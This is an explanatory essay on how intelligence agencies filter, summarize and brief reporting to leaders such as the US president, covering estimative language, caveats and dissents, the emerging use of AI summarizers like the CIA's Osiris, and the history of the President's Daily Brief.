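# AI summarization of intelligence and control over what reaches leaders

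## How intelligence reporting reaches a leader, and what a summary can lose

Intelligence agencies collect information about foreign governments, armed groups and other threats, assess it, and report their conclusions to the officials who have to act on them. They collect far more than those officials could read. In 2023 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery and maps, was taking in 70,000 new data points every second, according to *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. The President's Daily Brief, the classified digest for the US president and a small circle of senior officials, was about a dozen pages long under George W. Bush, according to *First Callers* (Treverton 2013), a history of the brief for the CIA.

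Nearly all intelligence reporting is left out before it reaches a leader. Officers, analysts, editors and aides have made most of these cuts, with help from search and sorting software. Language models, AI systems trained on text that can summarize, draft and answer questions, can now do some of this work. Any person or system that decides what the next reader sees is a gatekeeper. Some gatekeepers handle raw reporting, which consists of single-source reports that analysts have not yet assessed. The source may be an agent, an intercepted call, an image or a news item. Other gatekeepers handle finished intelligence, the assessments that analysts write from many such reports and that colleagues review before release.

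### Twelve reports from a border

In a hypothetical case, troops gather near a neighbour's border, and twelve raw reports come in over a week. Nine fit a military exercise: satellite images of tents and firing ranges, radio traffic about training schedules, and a local newspaper's notice of road closures. Two are ambiguous because they describe fuel and a field hospital moving forward, which either an exercise or an invasion might need. In the twelfth, a moderately reliable human source says that commanders have orders to attack.

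Counting the nine reports would be misleading, because most of them would look the same whether the troops were preparing for an exercise or an attack. An army that wanted to hide an attack would announce an exercise and pitch the same tents. The twelfth report bears most directly on what the troops intend, but it depends on one person's word.

### From the source to the leader

British doctrine divides intelligence work into four stages that can run at once: tasking (deciding what to find out), collection, analysis and assessment, and dissemination to decision-makers. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) describe this cycle in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, and expect AI to be introduced at the collection or analysis stage.

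The twelfth report starts as a conversation. The officer who meets the source writes it up, and a reports officer decides whether to circulate it and how to describe the source without exposing him. Either officer can hold the report back or make it less clear, for instance by leaving out that the source heard of the orders second-hand. The US has a faster channel, the CRITIC message, for news that cannot wait for the usual steps. CRITIC messages have their own directive, number 190 in *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies. Someone still has to judge that a report from one moderately reliable source justifies a CRITIC message.

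Next comes triage, the sorting of incoming reports by importance to decide which get read. An analyst skimming a queue can miss the report, and so can a program that ranks the queue. Hughes and colleagues worry that AI triage would keep searching "the same haystack" and, if tuned to familiar patterns, could miss whatever lies outside them. They used interviews, focus groups and a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials, so this is a reasoned warning, not a measured effect.

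If the report gets this far, an analyst weighs it against the other eleven. Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires American analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumption, consider other explanations and acknowledge significant contrary information. The analyst may still decide that the source is wrong and leave him out of the text. In Britain there should be a record of that choice, because under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) analysts keep a fully referenced version of each product. That version, which the leader does not normally get, includes notes on contradictory information that affects a judgment.

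Other agencies then review the draft. The most formal version of this review produces a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of one question by all the US agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts inside ODNI, commissions a draft, senior officials from every agency coordinate it, and the agency heads consider the result. Representatives go through the text line by line, assign a confidence level to each key judgment and ask collectors about the sources, according to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*. Items for the daily brief go through a much faster review. In the border case, the agencies settle on "likely an exercise, low confidence", and one agency dissents because it gives the human source more weight.

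Negotiating over a text can weaken its judgments. John McLaughlin, who once ran the estimates process, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that judgments get "watered down in negotiations", a remark that the Congressional Research Service repeats. According to a declassified CIA text on estimates, "many of the sharp edges can be lost" as more people join in. Too little coordination is also a risk, because when one agency writes alone, an agency that would have dissented may never see the draft. The CIA stopped co-authoring the National Intelligence Council's assessments in 2025, officials told Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *‘Little lily pads’: US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*. The council's output slowed, according to two people familiar with the matter, though an ODNI official said it was close to "historic trendlines". In another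 version of the Reuters report, which Drudge Retort excerpted as *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, an intelligence official said that the CIA had recently resumed co-authoring some assessments.

The judgment still has to get into the daily brief. CIA officers write much of the brief and ODNI oversees it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard moves production of President's Daily Brief from CIA* (2025) reported that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, was moving its assembly to her own headquarters. Treverton describes the routine of about 1995, in which a staff chose the next day's items, senior officials reviewed the draft in the evening, editors worked through the night, and intelligence officers called briefers presented the document to its readers and brought back their questions. The staff can leave out the border, an editor short of space can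 cut the sentence about confidence, and a briefer can spend the half hour on something else. The briefer's choice matters most when the leader listens instead of reading. Beth Sanner, who briefed Donald Trump two or three times a week in his first term, said in The Cipher Brief's *The President's Daily Brief* that he did not read the brief, and that she combined stories from several agencies into one account for him.

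### Likelihood and confidence

The agreed judgment on the border contains two measurements that readers often mistake for one. "Likely" is estimative language, a fixed word that analysts use for an agreed range of probability. The American ranges come from Directive 203, and the British ones come from the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

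| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
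| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% |

The British probability ranges have gaps between them, while the American ones do not. American analysts would call a 42 percent chance "unlikely" and British analysts would call it a "realistic possibility", so a summary that merges allied assessments can keep every word and still change a claim. British analysts use words because figures such as 55 percent would look more precise than the evidence allows. Their yardstick is also meant to stop them from writing that something "might" happen, which sounds like a judgment but matches no range on the yardstick. An editor can replace "likely" with "probable" without changing the claim, but replacing it with "may" or "is expected to" removes the link to a probability range.

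Analytic confidence, which both countries rate as low, moderate or high, measures how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. Someone who has tested a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has a 50 percent chance, but someone handed an untested coin might give the same 50 percent with low confidence and would change the figure after a few unexpected results. British analysts base the rating on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where doubt remains and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

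The scales for likelihood and confidence are hard to use together. A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024 and which covers events up to April 2019, calls them "separate but not separable". In its example, an analyst could plausibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia. The paper calls it nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, since nobody can be that sure on weak evidence. Agencies disagreed about what confidence should measure, and senior readers were confused when one sentence used both scales. In 2013 a senior ODNI official ordered separate statements for the daily brief, and the 2015 directive forbids combining a confidence level with a likelihood in one sentence. In the paper's view, the confusion continued despite the rule, and most products seemed to default to "moderate"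 confidence.

Under the rule, the agencies state the border judgment in two sentences: "The troops are likely conducting an exercise. The agencies have low confidence in this judgment because the evidence on intentions is thin." "Likely" leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the troops are doing something else. "Low confidence" means that one more good report could change the judgment substantially, not that the judgment is probably wrong. A leader who knows this may want to order more collection or take a modest precaution before relying on the judgment.

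### Caveats and dissents

A caveat is a stated limit on a claim, such as a single source or an untested assumption. Under Directive 203, analysts can flag a source's access, motivation and possible bias, the age of the information, and possible deception. For the twelfth report, the caveat might be that the source has been right before, but he did not see the orders himself and nothing else confirms them. A leader who reads this can ask whether anyone else could confirm the orders. If a judgment depends on an assumption, for example that an attack would need more fuel than the images show, analysts should state the assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong.

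A dissent is an agency's recorded disagreement with a joint judgment, often in a footnote or a text box. The practice arose because a National Intelligence Estimate was, from 1950, the finding of the director of central intelligence. The other intelligence chiefs could not outvote him and he could not make them agree, so they put their disagreement in footnotes. Estimates now state the official position of the director of national intelligence, and the law calls for alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", which leaves the National Intelligence Council some discretion. Under Directive 203, analysts should bring significant differences to customers' attention, and the same applies under the British standards where departments cannot agree.

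Dissents show a leader where people with access to the same evidence disagree, and why. They also ease the bargaining over wording, since an agency with a footnote has less need to dilute the main text. But a reader can choose whichever view suits them. The Congressional Research Service reports a worry that public debate over estimates would lead to "cherry picking" of congenial views. Sanner gave an example that could support the case for dissents or the case against them. When reporters asked Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, about a 2025 assessment on Venezuela that did not match policy, he said that he agreed with the FBI's position in it. Sanner counted this in the assessment's favour, because the assessment had laid out what the agencies thought and why.

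### Loss by selection and loss by compression

A summary has to leave things out, and leaders don't need most of what it omits. An omission does harm when the missing information would have changed a decision. Such information can be lost in two ways.

In loss by selection, an item never moves up the chain. If triage discards the twelfth report, the analyst can follow every rule in Directive 203 and still write, from the other eleven, that the troops are very likely exercising, with moderate confidence. The assessment carries no caveat about the missing report's source, and the agency that would have dissented may have nothing to dissent about. The triage error has produced a firmer judgment, and comparing the brief with the assessment would not reveal it.

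Loss by compression occurs when a summary leaves out an item's uncertainty, source or dissent. The full judgment might be shortened to "the troops are likely conducting an exercise", which is accurate but omits the low confidence, the human source and the disagreement. A further edit to "troops are exercising near the border" also removes the 20 to 45 percent chance that they are not. Comparing the summary with the assessment would reveal the loss, if anyone made the comparison. Unclassified summaries carry the same risk. In 2011, after the release of key judgments on Iran's nuclear program, the Congressional Research Service noted that some of the nuances of classified judgments get lost.

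### How a language model summarizes documents

A language model generates a summary one word or part of a word at a time. The model takes in a single text containing the instruction and the documents, and computes a probability for each possible next piece. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the summary ends. Training has shaped those probabilities so that the output usually reads as a fair condensation of the input. The basic procedure has no step that lists the claims in the documents and checks which ones the summary keeps. A user can ask for such a list, but the model generates it in the same way. Hughes and colleagues add that a model's output can mix sources of differing reliability, and that another model may then take that output as input.

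A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an archive is large, a separate step called retrieval first chooses which documents to give it. A common method splits the documents into passages and converts each passage, along with the user's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model then receives the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, perhaps the nearest ten. The wording of the question therefore partly determines which passages the model receives. If an official asks what exercises are under way near the border, retrieval will tend to return the nine reports that mention one, leaving room for only one of the reports on the fuel, the field hospital and the order to attack.

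## What agencies have disclosed about AI in triage and drafting

American intelligence agencies already use AI to sort and summarize information, and they plan to use it for drafting. The public knows about this work mostly from speeches, interviews and the trade press. Officials have disclosed much more about tools for unclassified material than about those for classified reporting, and they seldom explain who reads the AI's output before it is passed on.

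### Sorting what comes in

The agencies had software for spotting important news before language models became popular. The Indiana Lawyer's *Takeaways*, a 2024 article on the agencies and generative AI, describes a system that an analyst could set to phone them at any hour. The call could only tell the analyst to come in and look, because the event itself would be classified. A person therefore checks every alert, but when the system misses an event, there is no call to prompt anyone to check.

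An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes the Human Language Technology program at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The program automates speaker identification and translation in more than 90 languages so that analysts can triage millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant fraction. The author treats this as established practice but gives no figure for how often the program misjudges what is relevant.

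NSA officials have described newer AI as still to come. The agency's cybersecurity chief said in September 2026 that tasks that take days or weeks will be done "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). The NSA also plans a new mission center for AI, part of a reorganization due to begin in October 2026 and finish in January 2027. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) takes those dates from press reports that rely on an unnamed source.

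NSA analysts review the intercepts that the software selects. The software is meant to spare them from reviewing the rest, so even careful review will not catch an important intercept that the software left out. In the border case, suppose the order to attack had come up in a phone call in a dialect that the software translates badly. The call might have looked like small talk and ranked near the bottom of the queue, and the analyst who would have understood it would never have heard it.

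### Summarizing open sources

Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA built, is the best-documented summarizer in American intelligence. It writes annotated summaries of publicly or commercially available data, and analysts can ask its chatbot follow-up questions. By 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 US agencies were using it, according to The Indiana Lawyer, and it ran on several companies' models. An Aspen Institute paper (2024) presents Osiris as the most vivid example of how the CIA uses AI for triage, translation and transcription.

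The first reader of an Osiris summary is normally an analyst, who can decide whether to use it. The annotations should help the analyst return to the original articles, but how often analysts do so is not public. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, advised treating generative models as a "crazy, drunk friend" because they make things up. An analyst who follows the annotations can catch an invented claim, but the annotations won't lead to a relevant article that the summary omits. The Cipher Brief's contributor writes that platforms like Osiris are beginning to let policymakers query intelligence directly. Those officials could then read summaries that no analyst has checked.

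News reports in November 2026 said hackers had broken into an unclassified system that CIA and ODNI analysts use to study open sources. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) does not identify the system as Osiris. ODNI told Reuters that the attack had not affected classified systems or critical capabilities, according to Volny's Czech report, *Hackeři prolomili systém CIA*. Security experts warned that analysts' searches could still show an adversary which subjects they watch closely and which they neglect. That would help anyone who wanted to plant material in open sources, but the reports do not establish that the hackers obtained any searches.

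### Drafting assessments

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He was speaking at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. The accounts of his speech disagree about how much the machine did:

| Account | How it describes the report |
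|---|---|
| Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* | The CIA used AI to generate it |
| The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico | "Fully autonomous" |
| Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) | Written "without human involvement" |
| SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the organizer's summary | "AI-assisted" |

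All four descriptions are the writers' own wording, not quotations from Ellis. An analyst could have planned, corrected and signed an "AI-assisted" report, whereas nobody would have chosen the evidence or checked the text of a report written without human involvement. The writers do not say what the report was about, whether it drew on secret sources, whether anyone reviewed it before it went out, or whether it left the CIA at all.

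When Ellis spoke, the CIA had announced one report, and the other uses of AI he described were still planned. The next step was to put AI "coworkers" inside the software that analysts use, Defense One reported. He said they would "help draft key judgments" (an assessment's main conclusions, which may be all a busy reader reads), make the prose clearer and check drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. They would also help with triage and flag trends for analysts to examine. He expected them in all of the agency's analytic platforms "within the next couple of years". Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents, and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

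Each planned task could lose information differently. If a model drafts the key judgments, which leaders read first, an analyst who starts from that draft may never consider a different set. A model that edits for clarity might shorten "likely, with low confidence" to "likely". Checking the draft against tradecraft standards could catch that loss, because the draft would lack a confidence level. That check could not reveal a report that triage had discarded.

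Ellis promised that human beings would be "the ones making key decisions", according to a blog's copy of Politico's article, *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026). Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that humans would still be "looped into the process". Either phrase could describe an analyst who checks every sentence against its source or one who approves a finished draft in a minute. At the same event, Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, argued for keeping a human in the loop so that analysts can experiment without exposing policymakers to "unrefined outputs". His remark was a recommendation and does not establish that every agency follows the practice.

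The CIA has not settled how to label or vouch for machine-made analysis, to judge by Ellis's remarks. He said that analysts were already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite it, according to The Cipher Brief's contributor, who lists four open questions:

- how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis
- how much confidence to attach to a machine's findings
- how to separate machine synthesis from human judgment
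- what standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence

The third question matters most to a leader, because "the agencies have moderate confidence" means something different if a model chose the rating and analysts only approved it.

### Products that go out with little review

In a passage on the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the automated analysis of video and satellite images, a contributor to The Cipher Brief writes that some AI-generated products go to senior policymakers "with minimal human involvement". The contributor names neither the products nor the recipients. Officials often say in speeches that a person stays between the machine and the decision. If the contributor's claim is accurate, these products are an exception.

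How worrying this is depends on what the products contain. If a program counts vehicles at a known base, an analyst can check its count against the image. But to check a program that decides which of a thousand bases to bring to a policymaker's attention, an analyst would have to look at the bases it left out. The contributor's phrase could describe either program. The agency has also sought a more flexible tool. In December 2023, according to The Indiana Lawyer, it asked companies to propose a model that would draw geospatial intelligence from its imagery in response to spoken or typed requests, but that does not mean any company delivered one.

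The Defense Intelligence Agency has a tool called ChatDIA. SCSP's summary describes technical experts working with military commands to deploy tools like it in as little as three months, and cites US Indo-Pacific Command. The summary does not explain what ChatDIA is used for, such as summarizing or searching intelligence, or who checks its answers.

Agencies outside the United States have disclosed less. Semafor mentions that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI in 2024, but doesn't say for what. Sir Richard Moore, identified in SCSP's summary as the MI6 chief, said that AI shortens the time between collecting battlefield information and acting on it. Neither remark covers what British ministers read, and none of these accounts mentions Australian agencies.

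### The rules

Directive 203, the 2015 standard for American intelligence analysis, applies to a finished assessment whether an analyst or a model drafted it. An assessment that hides that a claim rests on a single source violates the directive in either case. But the directive predates analysts' use of language models, and it governs what analysts do with the reports they have. A Cipher Brief contributor argues that such standards "were built for human workflows" and that agency leaders should deliberately redesign them rather than abandon them.

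In March 2026 ODNI was working on a new policy framework and accompanying standards to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools, according to an anonymous official quoted in Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). That description does not cover caveats, dissents or the completeness of summaries. ODNI does not appear to have published a finished framework. Tulsi Gabbard resigned as Director of National Intelligence in June. Her successor, Jay Clayton, also took on the White House's AI portfolio in October, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). He is therefore responsible for both the agencies' AI standards and wider technology policy.

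A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with companies that make the most advanced models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). Collins adds that the memorandum ordered agencies to buy AI faster.

Congress has considered more specific rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), numbered S.4615, contains a title on AI with eleven sections. Judging by the headings, several could affect summaries and briefings:

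| Section | Heading |
|---|---|
| 703 | Improvements for AI policies, standards and guidance |
| 705 | Reports on novel uses of AI technology |
| 706 | Clear labeling of AI outputs for targeting workflows |
| 708 | Research on how adversarial AI systems interact with the agencies' systems |
| 711 | Prohibition on certain AI models on the agencies' systems |

Outside the AI title, section 603 covers analytic standards for all-source products, which are assessments that combine every type of reporting. The labeling section is the most concrete of these provisions, but its heading mentions only targeting, the selection of things to strike. An analyst choosing a target might learn that a machine produced a recommendation, but a leader reading an assessment would get a similar notice only if section 603 or 703 provides one. The bill would also repeal the legal basis for the agencies' joint chief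 data officer and close their innovation unit.

The committee reported the bill on 20 May 2026, and the Senate placed it on its calendar, which makes it eligible for debate. Its progress since then is unclear. Its requirements will not bind agencies unless Congress enacts them, in this bill or another.

### The President's Daily Brief

Nothing appears to be public about AI selecting, drafting or editing items in the President's Daily Brief. Ellis's published remarks concern the CIA's analytic platforms, not the brief. Later in 2026, a CIA spokesperson answering a question about rivalry with ODNI, which leads the brief, said the CIA "participates fully" in it, according to The Straits Times. The spokesperson gave no information about either organization's software.

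AI could still affect the brief indirectly, for example if a CIA analyst relied on an Osiris summary of the foreign press when drafting an item. This is an inference from how the brief is made, not something an agency has disclosed. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA, doubted in 2024 that a president would ever accept "the black box just told me so." Her remark gives reason to expect a person to stand behind each judgment. It offers less reassurance about the evidence, because an analyst can sincerely defend a judgment without knowing which reports a machine left out.

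### How far to trust the disclosures

In 2024 officials would not say whether they were using generative AI for anything major on classified networks, so Osiris, an unclassified tool, became the standard public example. It may be a poor guide to any classified tools, because an analyst can easily check a summary of a newspaper article but may have no second source for checking a summary of an agent's report.

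Agencies have disclosed few numbers, and those measure activity, not results. The Decoder describes Ellis's figure of about 300 AI projects as projects "tested," while SCSP's summary describes them as projects the CIA is "already managing." Neither description shows how many worked. The published accounts of his speech don't give the recall of any triage tool, meaning the share of important reports it kept. Vendors' figures are also hard to assess. According to The Indiana Lawyer, the contractor Rhombus Power predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 percent certainty. Judging that forecast would require knowing how many invasions the company predicted that never happened.

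Ellis said that the CIA wanted several suppliers so that no "single company" could constrain it, and Osiris already draws on several models. That protects the agency if one company withdraws or restricts its product. But a tool's omissions could change when the model behind it does, so the CIA would have to repeat any tests after every switch.

Many of the speakers were also promoting something. Collins's article advertises tickets to a conference on the subject. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, gave his main speech on AI at an Amazon Web Services event and said he had invited leaders of Amazon and other companies to the CIA. Bruce Frost, who spoke at SCSP's event about how AI speeds up credible assessments, is a vice president at Rhombus Power. These interests help explain why the speeches emphasize speed, though they do not make the claims false.

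People with less interest in promoting AI have been more critical. At a University of Virginia conference in April 2026, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame warned of "rapidity and recency bias" in AI models and recalled the lessons of the Iraq intelligence failure. McCool answered that AI would help with confidence levels if experts integrated it properly, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). Neither offered measurements. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in the CIA's own journal, that digital platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, and that these pressures "rarely manifest as immediate error".

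Edmondson's argument is relevant to the approach Ratcliffe set out in June 2026, when he said the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). An agency can correct course after an error that someone notices, such as an invented quotation. To correct for omissions, it would have to look for them, for example by having analysts read a random sample of what the software discarded. Ratcliffe did not mention such a check in the speech.

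## How human editors and briefers select the President's Daily Brief

The President's Daily Brief descends from a checklist that the CIA first made for John F. Kennedy in 1961. The closest look outsiders have had at how it is made is an hour-by-hour account that Drexel Godfrey of the CIA wrote in January 1970. Andrew Marshall, who had spent a couple of months studying the process, attached the account to a report for Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger had worried that the process might miss important information. Marshall (1970), in *Transmittal of Memorandum on President's Reading Package*, reassured him on that point but doubted that the president read the CIA's brief at all.

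### One day's issue in 1970

Four staff writers took turns running an issue. Two of them came in by nine and started on the overnight cables: State Department telegrams, intercepted diplomatic messages, agents' reports and military traffic. Their office director brought them reports too sensitive for the CIA's other daily publications. Later in the morning they sat in on the regional divisions' meetings and the planning meeting for another CIA daily to learn what analysts were already writing. Many candidates for the president's brief therefore started as topics another office had chosen to cover.

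After lunch the writers cut the drafts, added interpretation to some and rewrote a few "to make the message more pointed". At four they submitted them for review at levels up to the CIA director, and the reviewers asked for changes. At six that evening the staff sent the drafts to the White House so that the National Security Council (NSC) staff, who advise the president on foreign policy, would know what was coming. One writer returned at one in the morning to add late news, and the couriers left at six in the morning.

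In Godfrey's example, the White House Situation Room, which monitors incoming news around the clock, phoned overnight to suggest dropping an item because the president already knew about the subject. The writer dropped it, and the printed issue would have had no record of the call.

Other agencies had no formal say either. The staff tried not to contradict them but did not ask them to agree on the text, though they would have done so for an estimate. In the border case, the agency that believed the human source would have had no chance to present its dissent to the president.

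### Why an item gets in

Godfrey conceded that the criteria had "always been hard to define". The staff relied on what they supposed would interest the president and on what their reviewers thought he should see. Marshall got a more concrete list from the people who made the brief:

- one or two subjects that were obvious from the day's news
- surprises, such as a coup or the death of an important foreign official
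- running stories that they knew the president followed, such as Vietnam
- Soviet missile tests and new Soviet aircraft
- items that they included to make a record, so that nobody could catch them out later

Marshall believed the staff relied largely on the New York Times and the wire services to judge what was timely. Godfrey phoned Kissinger's aide Alexander Haig for direct guidance about every two weeks and did not want to wear out his welcome by calling more often.

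By about 1995 the staff still consulted four newspapers, but they knew more about their readers. Treverton describes how briefers returned by about nine and reported who had asked what and who wanted more. The staff then matched those interests against new secret reporting and the day's headlines. If no American newspaper covered an exercise on a distant border and no reader had asked about it, it could have been included only as a surprise, and it would have counted as one only if somebody believed the twelfth report.

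The best-known item in the brief's history, that of 6 August 2001 on Osama bin Laden, was written either because George W. Bush had asked for it or because his briefer had gathered from a conversation that he wanted it. During the review someone asked for more detail, so the CIA went back to the FBI, and a mention of 70 investigations related to al-Qaeda was added. The editors, not the authors, wrote the alarming headline.

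The authors meant to convey that an attack might be coming, but their few dry paragraphs read like history, and Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, described them that way. Bush said the item gave no time or place to act on. The intelligence scholar Richard Betts did not think it reflected very badly on the administration, since officials in tense times receive many vague warnings and little indication of which ones deserve resources.

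### Fitting the reader

The CIA created the Kennedy checklist in 1961 because the White House was receiving so many intelligence publications that it feared missing something important. The president's brother Robert had complained about missing a report he should have seen. Kennedy's military aide asked the CIA for a single document containing everything worth the president's attention, ideally small enough for a breast pocket. The first issue had 14 items, most no longer than two sentences, according to the CIA's booklet *Delivering Intelligence to Nixon and Ford* (2016). Kennedy sent questions back, one of them just before he left for Texas in November 1963, according to iNews Guyana's *CIA reveals its secret briefings to Presidents Nixon and Ford*.

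Later presidents got different forms, which the CIA booklet, Treverton and Beth Sanner, Donald Trump's first-term briefer, describe:

| President | How he took the brief | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | On paper | The present name |
| Nixon | On paper, through Kissinger | Legal-size pages, a table of contents, longer annexes |
| Ford | From a CIA briefer in person, until November 1975 | More detail, often close to 20 pages |
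| George H. W. Bush | Reading beside a CIA briefer and a senior adviser | About six recipients |
| Clinton | For a time, reading alone later in the day | Up to two dozen recipients |
| George W. Bush | Reading while a briefer talked | From 2007, sessions with the analysts themselves |
| Obama | On a tablet from 2014 | Links to background, video |
| Trump, first term | Listening, two or three times a week | Stories from several agencies joined into one account |

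Lyndon Johnson mainly influenced the speed of intelligence reporting. Marshall wrote that Johnson's constant demand for the latest intelligence increased pressure for a system that could keep up with fast-moving events, and by 1970 the main agencies had operations centers that never closed.

Some of this tailoring made the brief more rigorous. Kissinger thought the CIA took too much for granted about Soviet weapons, and the agency had to start separating what it knew from what it inferred.

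### The memo Nixon read instead

Kissinger's staff also prepared their own morning memorandum for Nixon, which went out under Kissinger's signature. In the period Marshall sampled, NSC aides wrote 60 percent of its items, Situation Room officers wrote 20 percent, and the rest were copied from intelligence publications. Marshall thought the memorandum was probably the only part of the morning package that Nixon read regularly.

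Only about a third of the items in the CIA's brief also appeared in the memorandum, so Nixon may never have seen the other two-thirds. Marshall supposed that they mattered less, because Kissinger's aides had chosen carefully. He still warned Kissinger that he could be in trouble if the CIA's brief included something important that his memorandum left out. The overlap might also have made Nixon feel safe skipping the CIA's brief. The secretaries of state and defense received that brief too, perhaps without knowing that the president seldom opened it.

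The aides' choices depended partly on how busy they were. One well-organized team supplied almost half of the NSC staff's items, while others sent something in only when they thought of it. One group valued the memorandum as a way to prepare Nixon for a subject they planned to raise later. One aide complained about filler on quiet days. A region could therefore be missing from the memorandum because nothing had happened there, or because the aide responsible had run out of time.

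The evidence about what Nixon read is indirect. Marshall relied on margin notes, which appeared in only about one package in six. Richard Helms, then head of the CIA, wrote that he was never sure how often Nixon glanced at the brief, but a summary chart in the same CIA booklet lists Nixon as reading it when time permitted. History News Network's *Did Nixon Even Read the CIA's Daily Briefs?* is skeptical that he did and argues that Kissinger's memos mattered far more to him than the brief, although only six of those memos from 1969 to 1973 were public when the article appeared.

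As a simple remedy, Marshall suggested ending the memorandum with a list of the other items in the CIA's brief, so that Nixon would at least know what he was skipping. He also proposed something more radical, a television screen on which the reader could choose subjects and the level of detail. The system would record what he read and send the record to the producers. That would have given the CIA the feedback it lacked, but it would also have encouraged the agency to supply more of whatever the president already liked.

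### Who could notice a gap

Rival agencies offer some protection against a CIA blind spot. John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, tried to involve more of them in the drafting but still estimated the CIA's share at 95 percent. His deputy for analysis, Thomas Fingar, recalled that by the time he left, analysts from more than one agency had contributed to roughly 70 percent of the pieces. Both figures could be right if CIA analysts usually wrote the pieces and consulted other agencies.

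Clinton could compare the brief with the State Department's *Morning Summary*. His second national security adviser, Sandy Berger, gave him both because he found the brief "a short album of snapshots". Colin Powell ended the summary in 2001 because he considered it unnecessary for his own needs.

A second reader of the same text can also catch a problem. John Hamre, Clinton's deputy secretary of defense, said that a counterpart would always phone him with a question about something in the brief. Sanner assumed that if anything urgent came up on a day without a briefing, another West Wing reader would tell Trump. But the brief's readers did not all get the same material. In 2006, a CIA official told a court that briefers met the president and senior officials six mornings a week, with a binder for each official (Aftergood, 2006, *CIA on the President's Daily Brief*). Dick Cheney's briefers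 added papers on subjects he had asked about, and Hamre's chose the most important items for him.

Trump's second administration cut the number of people who read the brief. Lillis, Atwood and Cohen (2025), in *Trump administration has tightly restricted access to president’s daily intelligence brief*, reported that his chief of staff at first approved access personally and that Gabbard later took over. One proposal from the administration's first days would have limited the brief to a handful of officials and about ten articles a day. A former official said that a smaller audience might make analysts franker, because they would worry less about leaks. George H. W. Bush had given the same reason for his short list of readers. The former official also said that the brief "level-sets" the national security team, and others feared that senior officials would end up with slightly different versions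 of the intelligence. With fewer readers, there are also fewer people who could tell the president about an item he missed.

A briefer can answer questions about the written brief. On a Saturday in August 1991, the last item in the brief reported that a coup attempt in the Soviet Union was very likely. Bush asked Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, whether to take it seriously, and Gates said yes and explained why. The coup attempt followed within days. Gates had been the CIA's deputy director and told the story to the agency's credit, so it is weak evidence of how often such exchanges worked, but it shows how a question can draw attention to an item placed last.

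Briefers usually present material they did not write. Joshua Bolten, George W. Bush's chief of staff, thought it was hard for Bush to get past his suspicion of bias without talking to the author. This was one reason for the "deep dives", sessions in which the responsible analysts explained a topic to the president and told him what they did not know or were assuming. Fingar counted almost 100 of these sessions, involving more than 200 analysts, and judged that fewer than five had failed. The topics were still chosen first, so only analysts whose subjects were on the schedule took part.

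Later reviews cover only a few items. The 9/11 Commission examined the August 2001 item because thousands of people had died. The prospect of an inquiry can make editors careful, but it also led the 1970 staff to include items for the record, which took up the president's attention to protect the agency.

### Access, brevity and the reader's tastes

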